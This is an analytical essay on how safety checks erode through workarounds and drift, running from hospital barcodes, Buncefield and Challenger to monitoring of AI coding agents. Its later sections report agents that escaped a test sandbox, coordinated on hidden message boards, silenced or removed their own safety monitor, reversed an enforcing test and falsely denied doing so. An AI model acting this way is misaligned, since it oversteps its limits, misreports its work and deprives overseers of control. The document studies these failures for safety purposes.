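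The equipment they studied is now about twenty years old, but a 2025 review, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, still lists unusable barcodes, interruptions and a poor fit with clinical routines. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* defines workarounds as "informal temporary practices" for handling exceptions. That definition fits a nurse coping with a chewed wristband on a busy night, but not a belt ring of spare barcodes, which a nurse has prepared in advance and presumably means to reuse. Nurses can also work around reporting rules. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* mentions nurses who avoided having to report errors by changing what they counted as an error.

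Koppel and colleagues observed that staff sometimes muted the device because they worried that its alarms would disturb patients. This is difficult to classify. The researchers counted it as a workaround, and it is also plainly silencing, because a nurse won't hear the next warning. But these systems can also show warnings on a screen, so a nurse who mutes the sound at night and looks at the screen after every scan still gets the warnings without disturbing patients. That is closer to repair, since she is doing extra work to make an unsuitable alarm usable on the ward. If she has left the cart in the corridor or doesn't look at the screen, she has only silenced the alarm, and an inspector could not tell which she had done from the volume setting.

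### A stuck gauge and a missing padlock

Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, held six million litres of fuel and had two devices to prevent overflow. A gauge displayed the fuel level in the control room and triggered three alarms as the level rose. An independent switch, set above those alarm levels, was meant to sound a final alarm and automatically close the pipeline valves. *Buncefield*, the official account by the Competent Authority (Britain's safety and environmental regulators), explains how both devices failed on the same night in December 2005.

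The gauge on a petrol tank at Buncefield had stuck from time to time since a service that August. *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) lists 14 faults in three months. At 3.05 a.m. on 11 December, the gauge stuck again while the tank was filling. All three alarms depended on its reading, so none of them sounded. The control room was used to "working to alarms", so the supervisor waited for an alarm instead of following the level. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5.37. At 6.01, someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started a firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days.

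The control room was responsible for keeping the fuel in the tank, but in practice its duty had become to respond to alarms. This was reasonable only while the gauge worked, and staff knew that it often stuck. They used alarm clocks to time the filling of tanks and stopped logging the regular faults. Site managers and the maintenance contractor also knew that the gauge stuck, but settled for temporary fixes.

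The switch failed for a different reason. Its manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had given it a lever for routine tests, which had to be padlocked in its working position afterwards. TAV did not make this clear to Motherwell Control Systems, which installed and maintained the switch. Motherwell's staff seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and they did not fit it after the tests. With the lever unsecured, the switch could not work.

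The switch was meant to stop an overflow if everything else failed, but it had become a device that people tested periodically and then left unable to work. Neither the contractor nor the depot knew what the padlock was for, although the manufacturer did. This doesn't fit any of the four kinds of behaviour, since nobody had decided to dismiss, silence or avoid the switch. People left it useless while carrying out the routine that should have shown it was working. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, five companies were convicted and had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

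### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

In 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning system that estimated which emergency department patients were developing sepsis. Specialist nurses outside the department watched the results on a tablet and telephoned the emergency doctor about high-risk patients. *Repairing Innovation* (2020), by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, examines how this arrangement worked.

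Officially, the nurse only had to pass on the alert. But the nurse was calling from another part of the hospital about a patient they had never seen, and the doctor might want to know why the system had flagged that patient. The model gave no explanation that the nurse could repeat, so nurses began reading patients' records before they called, to be ready to discuss the case. They also learned to avoid calling at bad moments and to raise the subject without seeming to tell the doctor what to do. Elish and Watkins call this repair work, because the system had disrupted the usual relations between nurses and doctors, and the nurses had to restore them before anyone could use the alerts.

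Elish and Watkins's study shows convincingly that the alerts reached doctors in a usable form because nurses did work that the designers had not planned. The researchers worried that hospitals would overlook this work. If managers credit the software with all the results, they may decide that the calls don't need such experienced nurses. The study relied mainly on interviews at one hospital, so it can't show how many lives the nurses' work saved, or whether the same nurses would have done as much good without the software.

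### What separates good adaptations from bad ones

The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel distinguishes work as imagined, which is how designers and managers picture a job, from work as done, which is how people do it with the time and equipment they have. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), he argues that work usually goes right because people adjust to conditions that no procedure covers. An organisation that tried to eliminate these adjustments would therefore lose one of its main sources of safety. With Sepsis Watch, for example, many doctors would probably have stopped listening if the nurses had simply read out each alert, as the plan assumed.

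Hollnagel accepts that the same kind of adjustment sometimes leads to an accident. This makes his view hard to apply beforehand, because someone deciding whether to allow an adjustment needs to know whether it will be safe. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, also assume that operators generally act in good faith, but they count "following procedures even when they seem unnecessary" as part of keeping a system safe. Buncefield supports them, because the padlock seemed unnecessary.

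A more practical way to judge an adaptation is to ask who now does the monitor's job and whether they can do it. A doctor who dismisses an allergy alert because the patient has taken the drug safely for years already has evidence that the patient tolerates it. An override with the common reason "will monitor" depends on someone watching the patient later, so it is justified only if somebody then orders the blood tests. The override record alone can't establish whether they did. When a patient's barcode is stuck to a doorjamb, scanning it no longer confirms who the patient is. The patient is still protected if the nurse reads the name on the wristband, but not if the nurse relies on the scanner's beep.

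Deepwater Horizon shows that people given a safety duty must also be able to carry it out. Transocean had made particular people responsible for sounding the general alarm, and they had the sensor readings in front of them. But the arrangement depended on an officer correctly interpreting many gas alarms at once, with very little time to do so. A better compromise might have been to have a single sensor alert only the bridge, and several sensors together set off the siren automatically.

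Asking what would stop an overflow if the gauge failed would not have exposed the fault in Buncefield's switch. People at the depot would have named the switch, and the maintenance contractor would probably have agreed. To find the fault, somebody had to check the switch as the testers had left it. Asking who does the job is much less useful when people don't know that they have changed something than when they do.

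The alarm clocks at Buncefield are the most difficult to judge. Staff were using them to try to do the gauge's job, and the method presumably worked on most nights. But staff can use a clock to work out how full a tank is only if they know the flow rate, and those in the control room had little control over the rate or timing of deliveries through two of the three pipelines. The clocks would have been a sensible precaution for one night with a repair due in the morning, but using them for several months made it easier for everyone to tolerate a gauge that needed replacing.

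## How organisations come to accept less than the requirement

Staff at Buncefield put up with a sticking gauge for more than three months, dealing with each fault as it came up. Nobody seems to have decided that the depot could do without a reliable gauge. This is an example of drift, in which practice gradually moves away from a requirement through steps that each seem reasonable. Drift is harder to catch than an override or a workaround because nobody has to knowingly break a rule.

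The terms "normalisation of deviance", "practical drift" and "migration" originally referred to different processes, though writers on safety often use them interchangeably. An organisation could be badly affected by one of these processes and free of another.

### The O-rings on the space shuttle

The US space shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and at each joint a pair of rubber O-rings had to keep hot gas from escaping. On some flights, the gas eroded the first ring. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, the second ring held each time, and NASA waived the requirements for the rings instead of halting the programme to redesign the joint. On 28 January 1986, a joint failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

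In *System Effects*, Vaughan uses the sociological term "normalisation of deviance" for the way NASA's engineers and managers repeatedly redefined departures from expected hardware performance as acceptable risks. Engineers had not expected the shuttle's O-rings to erode, so they treated the first damaged ring as an anomaly. They studied the damage, decided they understood it, and officially accepted it. They compared later damage with what they had already accepted, so the standard could move a long way without anyone noticing how far. NASA used waivers to change what it would fly with while keeping the wording of the requirement.

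Each decision made sense to the people making it. A flight with erosion might be followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. If the damage was unusually bad, engineers could attribute it to circumstances that were unlikely to recur. Once erosion became common, they took its regularity as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. Every mission also had anomalies in many parts of the shuttle, so the erosion didn't stand out.

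NASA stopped flights for faults that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. But it depended on Congress for funding every year, and keeping to the launch schedule helped secure that funding. Managers would not delay launches to thoroughly study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

NASA also held a formal four-level review before each launch. The review was adversarial and open to all the engineers' findings, but it failed to stop the drift because the reviewers relied on the project engineers for their evidence. Each approval then became part of the case for the next flight. The way NASA divided up the work made it hard for anyone outside the project to see how serious the erosion was, even though everyone at the agency knew about it and nobody hid it. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. NASA's internal safety staff could not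 run their own tests to challenge the engineers' conclusions.

In Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster, NASA's staff were strict about protocol, and having followed all the rules convinced them that they had done everything possible for safety. An auditor looking for broken rules would have found properly approved exceptions. Popular accounts tend to miss this. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, for example, describes the deviations as departures from safety protocols.

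### Two helicopters over Iraq

Scott Snook's publisher, Princeton University Press, defines practical drift as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". It doesn't require any official decision. Snook developed the idea to explain why American fighter pilots had shot down American helicopters.

After the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 pilots patrolling this no-fly zone mistook two US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, puts the death toll at 26. The same radar aircraft controlled both the fighters and the helicopters, and its crew was responsible for tracking everyone in the zone.

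The rules required fighters to sweep the zone before other aircraft entered, but Army helicopters had got used to going in earlier. Inside the zone, they also routinely kept the radio frequency and identification code meant for flights outside it, which made it harder for the fighters to hear or recognise them. The National Interest's *Tragedy* adds that the day's flight orders had no detailed information about the helicopters. The controller on the radar aircraft therefore did not pass any on, and the F-15 pilots did not know that friendly helicopters were in the area.

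Snook argues that the written procedures were designed for occasions when the Army and Air Force had to coordinate closely, which was rare. On ordinary days, each group could do its job without them, so each developed habits that suited its own work while assuming that the others were still following the procedures. Nothing corrected the habits or the assumption until the fighters and helicopters met, when the groups needed the procedures they had stopped using.

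Drift may not explain the whole accident. Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* begins with a 1993 statement by Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall that such missions had not required special training and that briefings beforehand were sufficient. Eflein calls this fatally inaccurate. If crews had never had the training they needed, part of the problem was in the plan from the start, and returning to the written procedure would not have fixed it.

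### Cost, effort and the edge of safety

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, looks at the pressures on people's everyday work. He pictures the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company goes out of business; beyond the second, the workload is more than people will accept; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe.

Management pushes work away from the first boundary by demanding efficiency, and staff move it away from the second by looking for easier methods. Both tend to bring work closer to the third. People constantly vary their methods to suit local conditions, and Rasmussen compares this variation to the random motion of gas molecules. If the pressures make some variations even slightly more attractive than others, the work will probably migrate towards the edge of safety over time. An accident may follow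 if someone crosses that edge and can't get back.

People rarely notice how close they are to the limit of safe operation. Managers see costs and workers feel their own fatigue, but a hazardous plant usually has several layers of protection, and disabling one has no visible effect while the others still work. One person's margin for error therefore depends on what other people have done to their own layers. Rasmussen concluded that such defences are likely to decay systematically where the pressure to cut costs dominates.

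Rasmussen used the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, to show how decisions by many people can contribute to an accident. Equipment added by the shipyard, overloaded lorries and too many passengers had made the ship less stable. Managers had also put its crew under time pressure and moved the ship to the Zeebrugge route, where the berth required a different docking procedure. People in separate departments and companies had made these decisions, each trying to save money or time, and none of them could easily see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen thought that preventing the act that sets off such an accident would achieve little, because something else would probably set it off later.

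Like Hollnagel, he did not think the answer was to make everyone follow the rules exactly. He pointed out that civil servants do exactly that, by working to rule, when they want to go on strike.

An investigator would need different evidence for each of these processes. The normalisation of deviance should leave a series of recorded approvals, each accepting a little more than the last. Finding practical drift requires watching what separate groups do and asking each what it believes the others are doing. Migration is more likely to appear in staffing, workloads and the number of protective layers that still work. The processes can overlap. The launch schedule at NASA, which Vaughan studied, created the kind of pressure Rasmussen described. Rasmussen's explanation also fits Buncefield fairly well, because the control room was busy and everyone assumed that a second device would work. Vaughan's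 explanation fits Buncefield less well, because staff stopped logging the gauge's regular faults and so left little for anyone to accept officially.

### Is it only hindsight?

After an accident, it is easy to pick out the small concessions that led up to it. Another organisation may have made similar concessions without having an accident, but nobody investigates those. Many concessions are also sensible, as when a hospital drops a reminder that doctors almost never act on. If researchers study only the disasters, ordinary adjustment will look like decline. Vaughan concedes part of this when she writes, about NASA's reforms after Challenger, that hindsight draws attention to whatever went wrong and that the mistakes the reforms prevented tend to be overlooked.

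The explanations also seldom help people identify a dangerous change in advance. An engineer who fully understood the normalisation of deviance would still have seen anomalies throughout the shuttle, with no particular reason to single out the O-rings. Rasmussen's boundaries have no units, so a manager can't use his diagram to find out how much margin is left.

The best reply to the charge of hindsight is that NASA repeated the pattern after Challenger. In 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth because a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had been coming off for years, and engineers had come to treat it as acceptable. The official investigators found the same pattern that Vaughan had described in her book on Challenger seven years earlier. NASA had transferred or retired the managers it held responsible for Challenger,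 so it is hard to blame both accidents on the same few people.

This is good evidence that the pattern is real, but it does not show that anyone can use the pattern to predict an accident, since nobody applied it to the foam in time. The investigators' agreement with Vaughan was also not entirely independent, because she worked on their staff as a researcher and writer.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reports that a computer simulation of Rasmussen's model reproduced the drift he described under a variety of scenarios. The result shows that his assumptions are consistent and would produce drift if they held, but it can't show how often they hold in real companies.

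People can also judge a concession when they make it, by asking what evidence supports it. The Columbia investigators criticised NASA for relying on past success instead of testing why parts were not performing as required. Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If the risk was the same on every flight, 24 successes are consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a chance of disaster of up to about 12% per flight. Anyone at NASA could have done that calculation before Challenger's last launch. It would have shown that a safe return was very weak evidence for accepting any particular fault, although it would not have identified the O-rings as a danger.

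### The search for drift in AI development

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for weaknesses of this kind before an accident. They examined how an AI developer uses agents to write its own code. They were concerned that staff might no longer be able to restrict, audit, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

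The developer in Carlucci and colleagues' study is a composite that they built from company documents, laws and research. It has reasonable safeguards. Automated monitors check the agents' work, people review code before adding it to the shared codebase, and at least some agents run in sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach. Carlucci and colleagues used three methods of safety analysis to examine what could still go wrong.

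#### Jobs without a named owner

Carlucci and colleagues began with the official description of how the safeguards should work. In Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), analysts take an outline of a planned system and list who controls each process, what action they can take and what feedback they get. AI developers don't publish such an outline, so the team wrote one from safety frameworks, risk reports and legislation. When these sources didn't mention something the system needed, the team recorded a gap instead of guessing. They then compared the resulting requirements with outside research, investigative reporting and whistleblowers' accounts.

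Carlucci and colleagues found four jobs that the public documents didn't assign to anyone: keeping the policy on agents' access to sensitive systems up to date, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter, pausing or restricting a model in use, and reporting incidents to the regulator. California law requires the assessments, summaries and incident reports. The companies may well have assigned these jobs internally, as the researchers acknowledge, but an outsider can't check.

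The documents were also much clearer about enforcing policies than about writing them. For example, they described a list of commands that agents may run without approval, but did not specify who decides what goes on the list. This omission clearly leaves room for the policy to loosen over time. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so fifty small exceptions could each pass review without anyone being responsible for reviewing them together.

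Carlucci and colleagues also report that a senior safety officer can approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but that nobody is named as having the power to cut its use back. The second finding seems slightly overstated, because their table gives the same officer the power to "authorise or restrict" deployment scope when making scaling decisions. Still, nobody is named as responsible for pausing a model that is already in use.

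#### Decisions that come too late

Carlucci and colleagues drew the chain of control for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), from the safety staff through the software engineers to the agent and the codebase. Analysts using this method ask how each control action could lead to a hazard. The controller might fail to take the action, take it when it does harm, take it too early or too late, or stop it at the wrong moment. The analysts then work out what could cause each of these errors.

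In one example, the safety staff shut down an agent after it has already produced something harmful. This can happen without human error or equipment failure. The staff may recognise the danger but have to wait for someone else's decision, or the alert may still be in a queue. Where developers specify how soon a person reviews a flagged interaction, it is about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. By then, a colleague may already have approved the agent's code.

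A fixed review delay can also become less adequate over time. If a new agent works ten times as fast as the old one, a half-hour delay lets through ten times as much work before anyone looks, even though the company could truthfully report that its review was as fast as ever.

#### Four ways a working system can weaken

Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) deals most directly with drift. Analysts describe work as a set of connected activities whose results vary from day to day, then ask what would happen if several activities were at the poorer end of their acceptable range at once. Carlucci and colleagues modelled six activities, including developers assigning work to the agent, the agent writing code, staff reviewing it and monitors checking the sessions. They identified four patterns, not all of them gradual.

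One way organisations come to accept less than the requirement has been called correlated control drift. Over weeks or months, permission exceptions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything real, and review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows. Nobody updates the agent's standing instructions after a model upgrade. Each decision has a reason, but they all respond to the same pressures and all weaken control. The same policies govern the developers, the agent, the reviewers and the monitors, so one policy change can weaken several safeguards at once.

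When two teams each accept a lower standard, the combined effect can be worse than either expects. Suppose that reviewers catch 90% of dangerous changes and that a monitor, working independently, catches 90% of the rest, so 1% get through. If reviewers become less careful and catch only 50%, the share that gets through rises to 5%, which a manager might tolerate. The team responsible for the monitor might separately reason that a drop to 50% in the monitor's catch rate would have the same effect. If both happen, 25% get through, although neither team expected the drop on its own side to let through more than 5%.

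Staff have a reason to remove a monitoring rule that has raised plenty of false alarms and caught nothing real, and doing so can seem like routine maintenance. But if agents attempt a certain kind of sabotage once every two years on average, a rule that would catch every attempt still has about a 60% chance of catching nothing in its first year. The hospital reminders that doctors ignored had more than 50,000 chances to be useful, while a rule against a rare event may have had none. Staff can't judge from such a rule's record whether it is useless, so they would have to test it with a staged attempt.

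The second pattern is sudden. When the company switches to a new model, the agent's behaviour changes overnight, but the monitors are still calibrated to the old model. This resembles a hospital changing versions of the Epic sepsis model but keeping the old alarm threshold. The mismatch lasts until somebody recalibrates the monitors, and it could become normal if they delay.

In the third pattern, which Carlucci and colleagues call codebase saturation, an agent's work gradually becomes the standard for judging its later work. Staff add the agent's code, tests and documentation to the codebase. The agent reads them before its next task, and reviewers use them to decide what looks normal. If the agent consistently misses one kind of security flaw, its tests will probably miss it too, and after some months code with that flaw may look ordinary.

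The last pattern concerns the explanation an agent attaches to its code. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code does what the agent claims, instead of working out independently what it does. Carlucci and colleagues think this would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time. It could happen with the first piece of code an agent submits, so it isn't really drift, but it makes reviewers less likely to notice drift elsewhere. Anthropic avoided a similar problem in Claude Code by withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier.

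#### How far the findings go

Carlucci and colleagues had only public descriptions of how the work should be done, whereas FRAM is meant for studying work as people do it, so they can't say whether any of the four patterns is happening at a real company. They used a language model to suggest candidate patterns, and note that other analysts might have drawn the system differently. They dropped two of their own patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

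Their use of FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, which would not be true of an agent deliberately trying to evade its monitors. The findings therefore cover what could go wrong without such an agent, and give little indication of how much worse one could make it.

Still, this partly answers the complaint that drift is visible only in hindsight. Carlucci and colleagues named the conditions before an accident, and a developer could check for them by counting its permission exceptions or comparing the amount of agent-written code with the number of reviewers. They did not estimate how many exceptions, or how much code per reviewer, would be dangerous, and they chose not to rank the risks because the public record has no data on how often they occur.

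### Are AI companies normalising deviance?

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, thinks AI companies are already repeating NASA's mistake. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, applies the term to a gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents. Willison (2025) quotes his argument that companies let untrusted output trigger consequential actions, find that it usually goes well, and then relax or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". They mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

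The comparison with NASA is imperfect, because NASA's engineers formally approved each departure from their own expectations of how the O-rings should perform. A company may never have accepted Rehberger's standard, which is that designers should treat a model's output as unreliable. If it hasn't, its growing trust in the model is closer to Rasmussen's migration than to Vaughan's process. The comparison works better for Rehberger's point about evidence. Willison worries that nobody will care about prompt injection until it causes headline-grabbing economic harm, but a lack of such cases is weak evidence of safety, as were the 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger.

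Anthropic's 2026 figures for Claude Code give Rehberger some support, since users approved nearly every command and often switched off the permission checks. But the figures are about users, and his claim is mainly about companies. Anthropic tested its classifier before making auto mode the default, so it did not rely on past success alone.

Other safeguards have had less testing. Carlucci and colleagues quote a statement by Anthropic that it had not evaluated how good its follow-up investigations were at catching the behaviour of misaligned models. Their composite developer also relies, for its most autonomous agents, on classifiers and sandboxes that it has not evaluated against its own list of risks. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing such a gap, but disclosure alone is not much protection, since everyone at NASA knew about the erosion. Rehberger's criticism applies more strongly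 to these safeguards than to the Claude Code classifier, for which Anthropic at least published a miss rate.

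## How AI laboratories monitor their own agents

Carlucci and colleagues studied a composite AI developer. OpenAI, a real one, disclosed enough about one of its monitors during 2026 for outsiders to follow a duty through several changes, though it often did so only after something had gone wrong. The duty is to notice when an agent working inside the company acts outside its instructions, early enough for somebody to stop it. OpenAI calls this misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend.

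### Coding agents in March

In March 2026, OpenAI described a language model that reviewed the work of its internal coding agents. The model read whole sessions, including the agents' chains of thought and the commands they ran, and passed the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the rest came mostly from custom or local set-ups.

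By then the system had run for five months on tens of millions of sessions, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 of these triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's Safety Oversight and security incident teams. That is roughly seven a day, few enough for people to read properly, and many came from staff deliberately testing the monitor. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI had reserved for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming.

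OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every session employees had separately complained about, along with others they had not. This test is fairly easy to pass, since employees can report only what they happen to see. Any agent misconduct that both the employees and the monitor missed would not show up in the comparison.

The 99.9% figure excludes what agents did during training and capability testing, so it does not show that OpenAI was monitoring nearly everything its agents did.

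### Signs in May, June and July

In July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's chain-of-thought monitors covered many of its training runs and most internal coding at the time, but "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

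OpenAI ran these evaluations with fewer safeguards because its staff wanted to know the most a model could do, and a classifier that blocked dangerous requests would have hidden that. That is a good reason to switch off a monitor that blocks requests. It is a much weaker reason to switch off one that only reads the transcript and alerts a person, because the model's score stays the same unless somebody decides to stop the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives a plainer explanation, that monitoring had historically concentrated on coding rather than research.

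OpenAI may have knowingly left this gap. Marcus (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that two employees had emailed executives because they worried that nobody was monitoring new models appropriately during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The newspaper had seen the messages but did not name the employees, and the quoted passage doesn't identify which evaluations worried them. If the employees meant tests like the ones in July, OpenAI had at least tacitly accepted the risk.

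The company also had warnings from other sources. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents on an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and found agents using a message board there too. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

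On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service until it failed, another alert led responders to discover a serious security compromise. They took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. The intrusion into Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

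OpenAI's explanation is that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Its August post gives the example of the team that noticed something in May. The technical report makes the failure look worse, because it shows that the company's own responders also found a message board on 27 June, only eight days before the July alert.

The decision of 27 June is the hardest part of the incident to blame on gaps in monitoring coverage. A monitor raised an alert, and people investigated it and understood much of what the agents were doing, but they let the run continue. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. The setting may have misled them, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things and an alert about an attack looks like a sign that the test is working.

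OpenAI's later statement, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, supports this. It says the company first understood the intrusion "primarily as a security issue" and afterwards as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A company dealing with a security problem finds the hole, closes it and carries on, which is roughly what happened between 5 and 7 July. If it suspected the agents themselves, it would also want to know what they will try next.

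### The August rule and its 30 minutes

In August, OpenAI revised both what it monitored and how it responded. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now required chain-of-thought monitoring of all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for its results) in which the model used tools. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, it required this monitoring whenever the model used tools.

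Coverage therefore depended on how capable the agent was, and no longer mainly on whether it was writing code. This change is sensible because a model that can break into other systems can do so during a test as well as at work. But to apply the rule, developers have to judge how capable a new research model is, and they learn that partly by running the evaluations the rule covers. The model behind most of the July activity was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI had set the threshold for monitoring at about the level of the model involved in the last accident. It would be safer to monitor every new model until tests show that it falls below the threshold.

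The most severe alerts now page security and research staff at any hour. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The change in the default probably matters more than the time limit. Under the August rule, being unsure is enough reason to pause, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

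The term "false positive" in the rule is still open to interpretation. The alert of 27 June reported activity that had in fact taken place. Responders who take "false positive" to mean that the reported activity did not happen would have to stop such a run. If they take it to mean that the activity is harmless, they could make the same decision as in June, well within the half hour, and believe they had followed the rule.

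OpenAI's technical report partly addresses this loophole. In it, OpenAI promises a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The company also promises to specify who may pause an activity and who may approve its return, one of the jobs that Carlucci and colleagues could not find assigned to anyone in public documents. Both were still plans in August. The 30-minute rule also covers only the most severe alerts, so whoever grades the alerts decides how often it applies.

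### Two instructions that agents read as permission

On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened its internal monitoring system during ordinary coding work. According to the company's summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, the agents "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" the safeguards.

In the incident of 3 October, a researcher had told an agent not to post on Slack, the company's messaging service, while it gathered material there. The agent decided that this also ruled out automatic safety alerts and suppressed them. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) adds that the agent had first concluded the opposite, and that an agent working under it had advised against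 silencing the alerts.

The incident of 6 October began when a user asked an agent to copy part of an existing program. The agent had been told never to disable the monitor. When it passed the job to a subordinate agent, it asked only for monitoring "as appropriate" to the code they were copying, and both agents took that as permission to leave the monitor out. They also reversed an automated test that had enforced the requirement. When the user later asked whether the monitor was gone, the agent wrongly said it was not.

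In the Slack case, the agent reinterpreted the researcher's instruction without changing its wording, stretching it to cover something the researcher had almost certainly not been thinking about. In the copying case, an agent first changed the wording from "never" to "as appropriate". An engineer who made that change in a policy document would probably have had to explain it to a colleague. The agent made it in a message to another agent in the middle of a task, where no one was likely to look for a change in a safety requirement.

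OpenAI did not give either incident its highest severity rating, P0, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and nothing stopped the runs automatically. The August rule on pausing therefore seems not to have been triggered. The ratings are hard to defend if they reflect only the slight harm the two agents did. When a monitor's alerts reach nobody, the next agent's misconduct could go unnoticed too, so the ratings should reflect what might have been missed.

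Treating every such event as an emergency would mean more pages at night and might make the staff who answer them less careful, though OpenAI mentions only "several" other cases, in which agents launched new deployments with monitoring turned off. The agents were still monitored, but the deployments they launched were not. This was a new kind of gap in coverage, because the agents were creating the activity that the monitor missed.

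OpenAI already required its coding agents to work under Auto-Review, a model that approves or blocks actions, like the classifier in Claude Code. Auto-Review was supposed to block attempts to get round security measures, and OpenAI has now added explicit instructions about keeping the monitor in place. The company also plans to require a safety case for every category of workload, meaning a reasoned argument that the monitoring is adequate, and to automatically terminate workloads that fall short.

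### Is it a workaround?

The Slack incident had much the same effect as a nurse scanning a barcode on a doorjamb. The work got done and the log kept filling up, but the check no longer served its purpose. The circumstances were also similar, since the stalled monitor was holding up the task, as a dead scanner battery holds up a drug round.

The comparison is less useful for deciding what to do next. A hospital can expect fewer workarounds once it fixes its carts and batteries, but OpenAI doesn't yet know what it would have to fix. It suggests that its models may not understand why monitoring matters, or that they may have "a propensity to evade misalignment monitoring in particular". Clearer instructions should help if the models lack that understanding, but a model inclined to evade monitoring would presumably find another instruction to stretch.

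Simple ignorance seems unlikely, because both agents considered whether to keep the safeguard, one had been warned by its subordinate, and the other had an explicit order. The false denial is also suspicious, though language models do make false statements about their own work for more mundane reasons. But a few incidents can't show that agents tend to evade monitoring, because OpenAI has not published how many agents faced similar instructions and left the monitor in place. An agent that prioritizes finishing its task may be just as likely to drop other things that slow it down.

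OpenAI said in October that it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation", and it plans to investigate with paired evaluations, among other methods. One useful pair would give an agent the same vague instruction in two settings. A generous reading of the instruction would silence a safety monitor in one setting and an unimportant notification in the other. If agents chose the generous reading more often when it silenced the monitor, that would be evidence of evasion.

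It seems fair to call both incidents workarounds if the word, like Akrich and Latour's "anti-programme", implies nothing about motive. A nurse's workaround spreads by imitation, ward by ward, whereas every copy of a model starts with the same tendencies. A hospital can also ask the nurse to account for the barcode, but only the people who let an agent edit its own monitor can answer for what it did.

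### The system of 29 October

By the end of October, OpenAI's monitoring requirement looked quite different from the one it had described in March.

| | Activity covered | Who received serious alerts | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Internal coding agents | Safety oversight and security incident teams | Review the session |
| August | Tool-using training and evaluations from GPT-5.6 Sol's capability upwards; all tool use by Astra-class models | Security and research staff | Pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false |
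| 29 October | All reinforcement learning, evaluations and tool use from Astra's capability upwards; most work by models above GPT-5.5 Thinking; all use of the coding agent Codex | Security and training teams | Investigate and intervene |

The differences between the table's rows are revisions to written policy. The table doesn't show reinterpretations, which left the wording unchanged. Responders made one on 27 June, when they decided that the run could continue, and an agent made another on 3 October, when it decided that safety alerts were Slack messages. OpenAI's change of mind about the July intrusion was also a reinterpretation, but it strengthened the duty by requiring responders to consider the agents' motives and methods.

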